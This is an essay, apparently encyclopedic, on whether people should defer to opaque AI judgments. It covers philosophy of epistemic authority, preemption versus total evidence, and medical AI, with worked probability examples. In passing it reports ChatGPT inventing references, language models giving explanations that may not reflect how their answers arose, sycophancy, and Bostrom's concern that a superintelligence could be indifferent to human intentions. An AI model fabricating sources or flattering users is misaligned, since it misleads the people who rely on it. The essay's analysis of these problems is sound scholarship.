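# Deferring to AI Judgments That People Cannot Understand or Verify

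## Understanding an answer, checking it, and trusting its source

Deferring to an artificial intelligence (AI) system means accepting its answer because the system gave it, without settling the question oneself. People have long deferred to doctors, engineers and scientists in the same way. Deferring to AI is harder to justify, because people cannot follow how the most capable systems reach their answers and have no way to check some of those answers. Deference differs from reliance, which means acting on a system's output whether or not one has thought about trusting it. A driver who follows a navigation app out of habit relies on it, while one who follows it because they believe it chooses better routes than they would also defers to it.

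In a simple medical case, a doctor examines a chest scan and judges it normal, but the hospital's diagnostic software marks a small patch of the left lung and gives a high probability of cancer. The doctor looks again and still sees nothing. The software may have detected a pattern too faint for a trained eye, or it may have reacted to some quirk of the scanner. The doctor must still decide whether to order a biopsy, book another scan or send the patient home.

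The doctor might come to understand the answer, which means knowing why that patch suggests cancer well enough to explain it, apply the lesson to the next scan and notice where it would mislead. The doctor could also verify the answer without understanding it, because a biopsy can confirm the cancer without showing what the software detected. Or the doctor might have grounds to trust the source, such as a trial in which the same software found early cancers that radiologists had missed. Such a trial is evidence about the software in general and provides no further information about this patient's lung.

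Understanding an answer, checking it, and trusting its source are different things, but people often confuse them. For example, someone may read a plausible explanation and say they "checked" the answer, even though a false answer can come with a fluent explanation. A sound check can also confirm an answer that nobody understands. The table shows the possible combinations of understanding and checking.

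| | Someone can check the answer | Nobody can check the answer before acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the reasoning** | A worked solution to a school algebra problem | A financial adviser's plain argument for a thirty-year investment |
| **People cannot follow the reasoning** | Two factors that a computer finds for a very large number, which anyone can confirm by multiplying them | An AI system's choice between two national energy plans for the next fifty years |

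In the factoring example, people don't need to trust whatever produced the factors. Mathematicians now accept proofs in the same way when a computer has checked them line by line and no person has read them. With the energy plan, the case for deferring depends entirely on reasons to trust the source, and most of the dispute over deferring to AI is about what those reasons could be.

The scan could go in more than one place in the table. If a surgeon can safely reach the patch, a biopsy will show within days whether the answer is right. If the patch lies too close to an artery, doctors can only wait to see how it develops, and waiting may harm the patient. Whether an answer is checkable depends on who is checking it, what resources and risks the check involves, and how soon the result is needed.

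### Why people cannot follow the route

In an older kind of diagnostic program, a programmer wrote the rules. The code might flag any spot that had an irregular edge and was wider than a set number of millimetres, and anyone who read the code could explain why it flagged a particular spot.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Numbers called weights set how strongly each quantity affects the next. Engineers usually start with random weights. They feed in a scan whose diagnosis they already know, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and have the computer shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this with many examples. The finished network may perform very well, but it contains no written rule about edges or millimetres. An engineer could print out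 every calculation behind the flag on the doctor's scan, but the printout would not amount to a reason for flagging it.

Games show how far such learning can depart from what people teach. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in 2018, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger described the chess program AlphaZero. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. After a few hours of playing against itself, it played better than chess masters, in a style new to the history of the game.

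A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to answer. Opacity takes two forms, which need different remedies. A lender's credit formula may be opaque to borrowers because the lender keeps it secret. The lender's own staff understand the formula, and a court or regulator could solve the problem by ordering disclosure. A large neural network is opaque even to its makers. Publishing all its weights would do little to help outsiders understand it, since the company's own engineers cannot read an explanation off the weights either. Only research can reduce this second kind of opacity. Interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network do, has recovered some of the structure inside large models but has not produced a complete general account of how a large model reaches its answers.

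Kissinger returned to the makers' ignorance in 2023 in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, which he wrote for The Wall Street Journal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They observed that generative AI systems have capabilities unknown even to their inventors. This limits what the doctor can learn by calling the manufacturer. The manufacturer can explain how it trained the software, on whose scans, and how well the software did in tests, which is useful but doesn't explain why the software flagged this scan.

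### What people already take on trust

Accepting an answer one cannot follow can be reasonable. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began with a list of ordinary beliefs for which he had no evidence of his own, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence takes years of training to understand.

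Hardwig's analysis applies to a patient and a doctor. The patient has no evidence for the diagnosis, but has good reasons to think that the doctor has good reasons for it. The patient's reasons support the claim that the doctor has made the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the medical case for the diagnosis. Hardwig concludes that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

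On this view, a layperson can rationally believe an expert without having done the inquiry, being able to do it, or being able to assess or even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig argued that if such beliefs were irrational, the members of a culture would become less rational as the culture's knowledge grew.

He argued that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are any good. Asking other physicians to recommend a cardiologist is sensible, but the layperson then depends on those physicians too. The layperson still has one important kind of reason for refusing to defer, which concerns the expert's conduct. The expert may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues.

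Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors about an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The team then examined some 2.5 million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig saw two ways to describe what they had achieved. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

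*Trust in Science*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, builds on this work. It describes a person as epistemically dependent on someone else when, for example, that other person has the evidence and relying on them is more rational than relying on oneself or spending the time to master the evidence. By that test, the doctor with the puzzling scan could well be dependent on the software.

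However, the analogy has a gap. In the physics experiment, the understanding was spread across a large team, but for each number in the paper, some physicist could have explained the step that produced it. With the scan, the patient relies on the doctor, the doctor relies on the manufacturer, and the manufacturer relies on a network whose workings nobody understands. It is debatable whether such a network "has reasons" in Hardwig's sense, but clearly no person has them.

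A human specialist can also give the doctor reasons on request, which the software may be unable to do. A second radiologist could point to the patch and describe what looks wrong. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will also give reasons when asked, but it generates them by the same learned process as the answer, and they may not describe how the answer arose. They can also be false. When Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology, the list looked convincing, but only one title was real, and its date was wrong.

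Reputation also works differently for software. A radiologist who was careful last year is the same person this year, but a manufacturer can retrain or replace its software, and good results for the old version do not necessarily carry over to the new one. The Wall Street Journal essay predicted that developers would retrain their models more and more often, which would keep the models current, but users would have to accept changing answers.

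Human experts also have colleagues who can check their work. Hardwig thought that bias and bad faith matter less among peers, because peers can test an argument on its merits and will expose the culprit. A hospital could use a second AI system to check the first, but two systems that learned from similar scans may make the same mistakes. The last difference is liability. A careless radiologist can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, which can give some reassurance to a patient who knows no medicine. Software can't be penalised in these ways, but its maker and the hospital can face penalties if the law holds them responsible. Kissinger asked in 2018 how the law should assign liability for an AI system's mistakes.

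In some ways, an AI system's reliability is easier to test than a human expert's. A hospital can test software on ten thousand old scans with known outcomes, which is too many to ask a radiologist to read for a test. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses this kind of demonstrated performance to argue that some AI systems qualify as epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than oneself to get the truth in some domain.

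### Defer whenever feasible, or learn to challenge

The best-known case for deference is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's "principle of epistemic deference" concerns a future superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human beings in virtually every field. Its beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true, "probably, on most topics", and so people should defer to its opinion "whenever feasible". Restatements of the principle tend to omit the hedge, and EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* is one example. Bostrom added in a note that people should keep their own view where they have good reason to think it more accurate, as they might about their own present thoughts if the machine could not scan their brains. But Bostrom thought this exception could largely be dropped if the superintelligence knew our opinions, because it could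 then also judge when to trust them.

The principle appears in Bostrom's discussion of what final goal people should give a superintelligence. This is a question of values, where checking is hardest. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. People in earlier ages accepted slavery and treated torture as entertainment, and people today probably make grave moral errors too. Writing today's convictions permanently into a machine would preserve those errors. Bostrom therefore favoured giving the machine an abstract standard, such as what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, and leaving it to work out what that standard requires.

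This is a strong argument, but superior knowledge alone does not justify deferring to a system whose aims nobody has established. The principle is about what a superintelligence believes, and people would have only its outputs. Bostrom warned in the same book that a machine could know exactly what people meant and be indifferent to it. The book's discussion of values therefore starts by supposing that people have already solved the problem of control and can give the machine any goal they choose.

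Kissinger and his co-authors take the opposite view. In The Atlantic in 2018, Kissinger worried about AI that reaches its goals but cannot explain why its actions are best, and warned that people who merely accept the results may lose the ability to think for themselves. In a 2019 essay quoted in *The Synthesizers in Charge* (2019), Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher called the transition from the medieval to the modern world the closest precedent for absorbing AI. Nye (2021) took from their later book, *The Age of AI*, the warning that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason.

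Their 2023 essay contains the fullest version of the argument. Enlightenment science, they wrote, advanced by steps that people could test and teach, so knowledge and understanding grew together. They argued that AI separates the two because it reaches answers by processes that remain unknown, and they feared that people would stop asking questions. Authoritative-sounding text, they wrote, encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. They asked when doctors will "no longer feel comfortable questioning" their imaging software. They did not want people to reject AI, which they thought could, when joined to human reason, discover more than human reason alone. They wanted people to learn "to challenge rather than obey", with training and practice, and societies to decide which questions to reserve for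 human thought.

*Genesis* (2024), which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, uses darker language. Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* review quotes the book's warning that opaque AI might "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". The book also retells the story of the Aztec emperor who met the Spanish conquistadors, took their advice and became their hostage, according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). Bayesian Investor's *Book review* quotes a passage on whether networks of AI systems, working too fast for people to judge, would draw humanity further into "a cycle of passivity", but finds the book abstract and vague overall.

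The historical part of the argument needs correcting. If Hardwig is right, people never stopped accepting unexplained answers. Modern science depends on this practice, and scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments unless a result is important and looks suspicious. But with AI, it can happen that nobody has the explanation. The warning is still serious when limited to those cases.

The call to challenge AI runs into a difficulty that Hardwig also identified. A layperson can always raise an objection, but it takes an expert to judge whether it succeeds. Radiologists can judge the doctor's challenge to the software as long as they can examine the disputed patch. But if an AI system knows more than every specialist, the only competent judge of an objection may be the system itself. The 2023 essay asks whether people can learn to question a model's answers without already knowing the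 right ones, and leaves this unresolved.

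## Replacing one's own judgment or weighing it against the machine's

A doctor who takes the software's flag seriously still has their own reading that the lung looked normal. On the preemption view, the doctor should set that reading aside and believe what the software's track record supports. On the total evidence view, the doctor should weigh the reading together with the flag. Both views began as accounts of how laypeople should treat human experts, and philosophers have only recently applied them to machines.

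### The case for setting one's own reasons aside

The preemption view grew out of political philosophy. Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces the reasons people would otherwise act on. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief, as she explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). In her earlier book, *Epistemic Authority*, she argues that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the question and "is not simply added to them".

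Under Zagzebski's test, a source counts as an authority for a person only if they judge, after honest reflection, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the source believes than by working the question out themselves. She accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority for a driver, but she thinks human authority also involves a bond of trust, which the system lacks.

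The main argument for replacing one's own judgment is about track records. Raz's example was an investor whose adviser is better at judging shares. If the investor follows the advice except when their own reasons seem strong, the exceptions will on the whole replace better decisions with worse ones. The same applies to a doctor reading scans. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%. If the doctor follows the software but goes by their own reading on one scan in ten, picked on a hunch unrelated to where the software is weak, their accuracy will be 93.5% instead of the 95% they would get by always following it.

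The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that the investor can only sell or hold, whereas a believer can also suspend judgment. Suspending judgment in some disagreements gives up a few truths, but it avoids the worst outcome, believing something false. Zagzebski replied that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that if it reports that the evidence is inconclusive, the person should follow it in that as well. The reply works less well for the scan, because the software never received the doctor's reading and so could not have withheld its answer because the two disagreed.

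Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption without relying on track records. In his example, a pupil, Sara, learns that Einstein rejected the claim that any two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience supports the claim, but Einstein had everyday experience too, and he weighed it with far more skill than she can. If she adds her experience to his verdict, she counts it twice, and her conclusion moves away from the one she has reason to think best. She should therefore give her own reasons no weight.

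Grundmann compares this to seeing red objects under a red lamp. Once people learn about the lamp, their impressions of red stop being evidence about the objects' colour, however vivid they are. For the same reason, he argues, a layperson cannot use preempted reasons to overrule the expert, even when the verdict seems absurd. Jennifer Lackey objects that if the authority's word is the only reason left, a patient would have no grounds for rejecting advice to take 4,000 pills an hour. Her *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) opposes any general policy of always adding or always replacing reasons.

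Grundmann answers, in part, that how absurd a claim seems is a poor guide to whether it is false. If someone lengthens a rope tied tightly around the equator by 12 metres, the gap between rope and ground will be about 1.9 metres all the way round, though most people expect it to be close to zero. An AI system that is more reliable than its users will sometimes give correct answers that look equally wrong to them.

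Preemption also has limits. It covers only reasons from the expert's own field, so a layperson can still reject a verdict because most other experts dispute it. It also doesn't apply if the layperson has reason to think that they hold evidence the expert lacks, that the expert has strayed outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. On this view, the doctor should set aside the impression that the patch looks normal, because it comes from the same image the software processed. If the software received only the image, the doctor can still use the knowledge that the patient once had surgery at that spot.

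The argument is harder to apply to software than to Einstein, though, because it depends on the expert having already weighed the layperson's evidence. Sara can safely assume that Einstein had noticed what ordinary events are like. The doctor knows that the software received every pixel, but because the software is opaque, the doctor cannot easily confirm whether the texture that looks reassuring to a trained eye affected the output.

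### What the doctor's disagreement is worth

A calculation shows how much the doctor would lose by dropping their own reading. Suppose again that the software is right on 95% of scans and the doctor on 80%, whether or not the patient has cancer. Suppose also that half the patients have cancer and that the errors are independent, meaning the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether the software is right or wrong. In 1,000 scans, the results would be as follows.

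| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | 760 | 190 |
| **Software wrong** | 40 | 10 |

The doctor and the software agree on 770 scans and are right on 760 of them, so agreement justifies about 98.7% confidence. They disagree on 230 scans, and the software is right on 190 of those, so about 82.6% confidence in the software's answer is still justified when they disagree. The doctor's reading affects how sure anyone should be, but the software's answer is always more likely to be right. Someone who weighs both readings would therefore pick the same answer on every scan as someone who follows the preemption view.

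The difference in confidence still has some value. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. A person who puts 95% on the software's answer every time has an average squared error of 0.0475, while a person who moves between 98.7% and 82.6% averages about 0.043. The gain is small, but the difference in confidence can change what the doctor does. If a surgeon would operate only above 90% confidence, the software's flag alone would be enough, but a flag that the doctor disputes would require a biopsy first.

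The software is right in 150 more of the disagreements than the doctor, whether or not their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and they score the same whenever they agree. The software's overall lead of 150 scans must therefore come entirely from the disagreements. How much their errors overlap does change the confidence levels.

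| Share of the software's errors on which the doctor errs too | Confidence when they agree | Confidence in the software when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 94.1% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the doctor catches none of the software's mistakes. When the two agree, the software is therefore slightly less likely to be right than it is on average, and any disagreement means the doctor is wrong. In practice, some of their errors are likely to overlap, because a blurred image can mislead both and the software may have learned from doctors' diagnoses. A doctor who assumes the errors are independent would then find agreement too reassuring.

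The doctor can do better than the software only by recognising a type of scan on which the software is weak. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have metal implants, and that the software reads only 60 of their scans correctly while the doctor still reads 80 correctly. The software can still be right on 95% of all scans if it gets 890 of the other 900 right. When the two disagree on an implant scan, the doctor is now right about 73% of the time. A hospital that used the doctor's reading for implant scans and the software's for the rest would be right on 97% of all scans.

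When a disease is rare, the doctor's judgment can be the better guide in some cases even if the software has no particular weakness. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 patients have cancer, and that the software is still right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, with independent errors. The software flags 95 of the patients with cancer, but also 45 of the 900 without it, so a flag is right only about 68% of the time. Among the flagged scans that the doctor reads as normal, 19 patients have cancer and 36 do not. Following the doctor in those cases and the software in all others raises overall accuracy from 95% to 96.7%. Before deferring to a flag, the doctor therefore needs to know how often flags are right among patients like this one, which can be very different from the software's overall accuracy.

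### Knowing when to withhold deference

The track-record argument thus holds unless people can pick out the right exceptions. Lange offers a rule for doing so. He first argues that preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts because opacity and machine authority make three standard objections to it more serious.

One risk is uncritical deference. Any authority can miss something that a layperson knows, but users of an opaque system with an excellent record may assume that it has already allowed for whatever they know, and so never raise it. Another risk is entrenchment, in which people who have learned to trust a bad authority disregard reasons for questioning it. AI systems can also select what their users see, and Lange says that they lack the hesitation, self-doubt and open reasoning that help people notice a failing expert.

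The remaining objection is that people who defer lose their own grounds for belief. A doctor who defers to a colleague can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's reasoning, but one who defers to opaque software gives up their own reasons and gets only a verdict. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticised Zagzebski's approach, which it calls "Hobbesian", before the debate turned to AI.

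These objections do not apply equally to every system. Entrenchment is a serious concern for a chatbot that supplies much of what a person reads, but less so for software that marks patches on scans. The claim about hesitation is too broad, since diagnostic software can report a low probability and a language model can express doubt. But users cannot tell from a single answer whether the system is more likely to be wrong when it expresses doubt.

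On Lange's total evidence view, the system's output is one reason among others, though often a very weighty one. His rule is that the user should defer to a recognised authority unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
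- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's rule is closer to Grundmann's position than the labels suggest. Grundmann also makes exceptions for verdicts outside the expert's field and for evidence the expert lacks, and he allows the views of other experts to count. A doctor who is right 80% of the time is not "comparably reliable" to software that is right 95% of the time, so the doctor's bare disagreement would not justify withholding deference under Lange's rule either. The two still disagree about whether the doctor's reading of the same image should affect the doctor's confidence in the software's answer. The calculation supports Lange on this point, provided that the doctor's errors are at least partly independent of the software's.

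The rule's usefulness depends on whether users can tell when its conditions hold. Sometimes they can easily see that a case falls outside the tested domain. If the manufacturer tested the software only on adults, a doctor with a child's scan knows not to rely on it. But a change in the scanner's settings may make the images differ just as much from the tested ones in ways the doctor can't see. A general-purpose language model, which people consult about almost anything, may have no stated domain to compare the question with.

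Signs of unreliability take many cases to detect. Suppose the software's accuracy slips from 95% to 90%, and a doctor treats ten or more errors in a hundred confirmed cases as a warning. The doctor would get the warning only about 55% of the time. A hospital that pools thousands of outcomes can detect such a drop much more reliably, so this condition is more useful to institutions than to individual users.

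A conflicting authority is easy to notice but hard to assess. If a second AI system disagrees with the first, the user needs to know that the second is about as reliable on this kind of question. Agreement between the two proves little if they tend to make the same mistakes.

The condition about new evidence works best for narrow systems, where users know exactly what information the system received. A doctor can be sure that software which receives only images has no record of the patient's old surgery. The doctor would find it much harder to tell what a language model has taken into account when it has the patient's full notes and has learned from vast amounts of medical writing. Lange suggests that the user can give the system the additional fact and ask for a new assessment. But if the answer changes, the system may be responding to the user's evident opinion instead of the fact. Bell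 (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, mentions this tendency, known as sycophancy, as one of the features that affect whether people are justified in relying on language models.

Explanations might help users apply all four conditions, but *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites discouraging evidence. Some researchers doubt that explanations improve users' understanding of a system, and others have found signs that explanations can create a false sense of justification.

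A preemptionist can object to Lange that if users often misjudge when the conditions hold, allowing them to withhold deference will lead them to override the system at the wrong moments, as with the doctor whose hunches lowered accuracy to 93.5%. This objection is stronger against individual users acting on impressions than against exceptions that a hospital defines in advance from its own data, such as "no implants". It also assumes that the system deserves to be an authority. Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet that standard, which includes sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect trouble. He considers well-tested medical imaging software among the closest.

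### Trusting an adviser that is unsure of itself

So far, the software's reliability has been a known number. But an adviser can also be uncertain whether its own opinions are the ones to trust. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such an adviser "modest" in *Deference Done Better* and ask what it means to defer to one. Their theory covers people, bodies of evidence and anything else that supplies probabilities, so it extends to AI.

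Under the standard principle, called Reflection, a person who learns an expert's probabilities should adopt them. Formally, π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A) for every statement A, where π stands for the person's probabilities, P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities.

Reflection fails for a modest expert when A is the statement "the expert's probabilities are ρ". A person who has just learned that A is true must be certain of it, but the modest expert, who holds those probabilities, is less than certain of it. The person therefore cannot adopt the expert's probability for A.

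Dorst and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has only two possibilities, such as a patient having cancer or not having it. The person starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The expert gives cancer a probability of 0.9 if the patient has it and 0.2 if not. The expert is modest, because even when it gives cancer 0.9, it leaves a 0.1 chance that the patient is healthy, in which case its figure would have been 0.2. Someone who knows this pattern and hears "0.9" can be certain that the patient has cancer, but Reflection would require them to stop at 0.9.

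Some philosophers repaired the principle by having people adopt the opinions the expert would hold after learning that it was the expert. This version, New Reflection, is consistent but too permissive. Suppose an adviser always gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever possibility is false. A person could satisfy New Reflection towards this adviser, but would lose every even-money bet the adviser chose for them.

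Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. A person defers to an expert if, for any decision, they would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with their own. The authors compare this to granting a power of attorney. They prove that the test is equivalent to a principle called Total Trust, which concerns estimates of quantities such as the size of a tumour or the payoff of a bet. An estimate here is an average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Total Trust says that if a person learns that the expert's estimate of any quantity X is at least t, their own estimate should then be at least t:

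E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E_π is the person's estimate and E is the expert's. The person's estimate must be on the same side of the threshold as the expert's but need not match it. In the cancer example, learning that the expert's probability is at least 0.7 raises the person's probability to 1, which Total Trust allows and Reflection does not.

The principle has to cover every quantity, because trusting an adviser about individual statements is not enough. Dorst and colleagues describe a case with three possible outcomes where a person passes a version of the test limited to the probabilities of statements, including conditional ones. One bet in this case gains 29 in one outcome and loses 3 or 13 in the other two. The person expects to lose 0.26 by taking the bet, yet the expert would accept it in all three outcomes. A system may therefore earn trust on individual factual questions and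 still be a poor choice for a decision whose stakes depend on several outcomes at once.

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own. Choosing which probabilities to hold is itself a decision, and accuracy can serve as its payoff, so anyone who would hand every decision to the expert would hand over that one too. The converse is harder to prove. It requires the person to expect the expert to be more accurate on every reasonable scoring method, meaning every method under which people expect to do best by reporting the estimate they really hold.

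In the cancer example, the person's probability of 0.5 is 0.5 away from the truth whether or not the patient has cancer, so their expected squared error is 0.25. The expert's squared error is 0.01 if the patient has cancer and 0.04 if not, for an expected error of 0.025. Squared error is only one scoring method, and Dorst and colleagues show that a lower expected squared error does not guarantee Total Trust. Total Trust is guaranteed in this example because the expert is closer to the truth in both cases.

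The example also shows a gap in the track-record argument. Copying the expert cuts the expected error from 0.25 to 0.025, but a person who combines the expert's figure with their own knowledge of the pattern has no error. The essay *local trust*, which builds on the paper, makes the same point about a weather forecaster whom a person trusts only about rain. If the person learns only that the forecaster's probability of rain is at least 75%, their own becomes 75%. If they learn that it is exactly 75%, theirs becomes 70%, because the forecaster is slightly overconfident at that level.

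Before hearing the forecast, this person would rather let the forecaster choose their bets than choose alone. After hearing it, they can choose better than the forecaster would. The forecaster would take a bet that is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 72%, but the person would rightly decline it. An expert's better record is therefore a reason to follow the expert rather than rely on oneself, but it supports preemption only if the person has nothing useful to add to the expert's answer. Grundmann's argument tries to establish this for cases where the expert already has all the layperson's evidence. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz reject a formal version of preemption by Grundmann and others, arguing that it is false under assumptions taken from reliabilism, which ties justified belief to reliable methods.

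The theory assumes throughout that a decision handed to an adviser is made using the adviser's probabilities and the value each outcome has for the person who defers. The theorems therefore do not support deferring to an adviser with different aims, however accurate its beliefs. They also do not apply directly to a system that gives a recommendation without probabilities, because the user cannot see which aims went into it.

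### Disagreements about treatment

In medicine, this assumption often fails. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of stomach or intestinal bleeding. Blood thinners would reduce the danger from the clot but could cause a serious bleed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician. A hypothetical, well-tested AI system recommends a full dose. The physician, Dr Parker, would prefer to give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

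Pozzi and colleagues use the case to criticise three existing proposals. The first is that clinicians should defer to the system because it is at least as likely to be right as they are. The second is that clinicians should be able to overrule the system, which many laws and guidelines also require. The third, from Kempt and Nagel, is that any disagreement should trigger a second opinion from another physician.

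Pozzi and colleagues argue against simple deference by pointing out that Parker and the system have different evidence. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Parker has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. Parker can thus tell that the case meets Lange's condition about evidence that the system did not consider. Pozzi and colleagues add that when a system draws on more kinds of evidence, it is harder to see how much weight each kind received, so Parker's successors may find the condition harder to apply.

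They complain that the guidelines rarely say when overruling the machine would be right. They cite the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where staff overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. The accident didn't involve medical AI, but it shows that a human veto can remove a protection as well as add one.

A second opinion would help less than one might expect. The original figures assume software that is right 95% of the time, independent errors, and equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. If a second doctor who is also right 80% of the time sides with the first against the software, the software's answer still has about a 54% chance of being correct. Three such doctors would have to agree against the software to make the human answer the better guess. If the second doctor sides with the software, confidence in its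 answer returns to 95%. In practice, doctors with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so their agreement counts for even less. In the lung clot case, Pozzi and colleagues also worry that waiting for another physician could delay urgent treatment.

They also object that a rule triggered only by disagreement leaves cases of agreement unexamined. A doctor and a system can agree on a wrong answer, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation". In the calculation, this happens in 10 of 1,000 scans if the errors are independent, and in 50 if the doctor shares all the software's errors. No rule about disagreements would catch any of these cases.

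Pozzi and colleagues conclude that clinicians should not have a standard procedure for every disagreement, and that some disagreements are useful even if nobody resolves them. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither side had proposed. They also doubt that AI systems perform as well as many people claim, but that doubt will matter less as the systems improve. Their point about values would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. Parker's judgment and the system's recommendation may both be cautious, with Parker's giving more weight to the bleed and the system's to the clot.

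Suppose a full dose leaves the patient with a 1% chance of serious harm from the clot and a 6% chance of a serious bleed, while with monitoring the chances are 3% and 2%. A patient who considers the two harms equally bad should choose monitoring, which has a combined risk of 5% rather than 7%. A patient who considers the clot three times as bad should choose the full dose, because counting the clot risk three times gives 9 for the full dose and 11 for monitoring. Both patients could defer completely to the system about the four probabilities. But if the system outputs only "full dose", that recommendation also depends on how bad a bleed would be for this patient compared with harm from the clot, and the system's accuracy about clots and bleeding is no reason to defer to it on that comparison.

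## Whether a track record can stand in for an explanation

In the comparisons between the doctor and the software, everyone knew how often each was right. A real hospital has to estimate this from past cases. If nobody can explain how the software reaches its answers, the hospital has to rely mostly on its past results. Doctors have accepted this kind of evidence before. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked out the mechanism in 1971. Doctors still had good reason to prescribe it before then, because they had seen it work in so many patients.

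### Reliability without understanding

Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. A person with good eyesight can justifiably believe that it is raining without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version for medical AI called computational reliabilism. They imagine an opaque system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI gives trustworthy results most of the time, hospital staff can justifiably believe that a particular dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

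Many researchers would rather make such systems transparent. A common method is to build a second program that shows which features of a mole, such as its size or colour, led a skin-cancer classifier to its answer. Durán and Jongsma object that the doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program describes the first one correctly. If the second program is also too complex to inspect, the doctor faces the same problem again. The objection is weaker against the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants medicine to use only models that people can read directly. To answer her, they have to argue that readable models would lose too much of what makes AI useful.

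A reliabilist still has to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence, taken from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model. They can look at how similar methods have succeeded or failed elsewhere, and they can ask experts in the field to judge the results. Durán and Jongsma also count transparency as evidence, though not as sufficient evidence.

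Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". A reliable system would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. Past results are evidence of this tendency, but so are the scientific knowledge that went into the system and other researchers' scrutiny of it.

The main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. This means that, given a random photo from each group, it would correctly tell which was which about 95% of the time. Durán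 loosely describes this as 95% accuracy. Wu and Zhang then assigned the labels at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, which they took as evidence that the first version had found a real pattern.

Durán argues that the score does not justify the belief that a given person is a criminal. Laws, courts and social conditions determine who counts as one, and the network had no information about these. Developers can also raise a score by selecting the data and tuning the settings. The labels recorded convictions and warrants, so even a perfect score on new photos would show only that the network could predict whom the police and courts pursue.

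Durán's approach could count against an AI system that made a real discovery. Critics could dismiss the face classifier because they already knew a good deal about crime, but a discovery that contradicted accepted science would also fit poorly with existing knowledge. Durán admits that different kinds of evidence can conflict and offers no general way to weigh them. The theory therefore works best where experts know enough to judge whether a system's results make sense, and gives less help with systems that outperform the experts.

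Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable prediction does not settle what to do, as in the earlier blood thinner case. Physicians may agree that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection but disagree about whether to give antibiotics before symptoms appear.

### Whether AI faces a double standard

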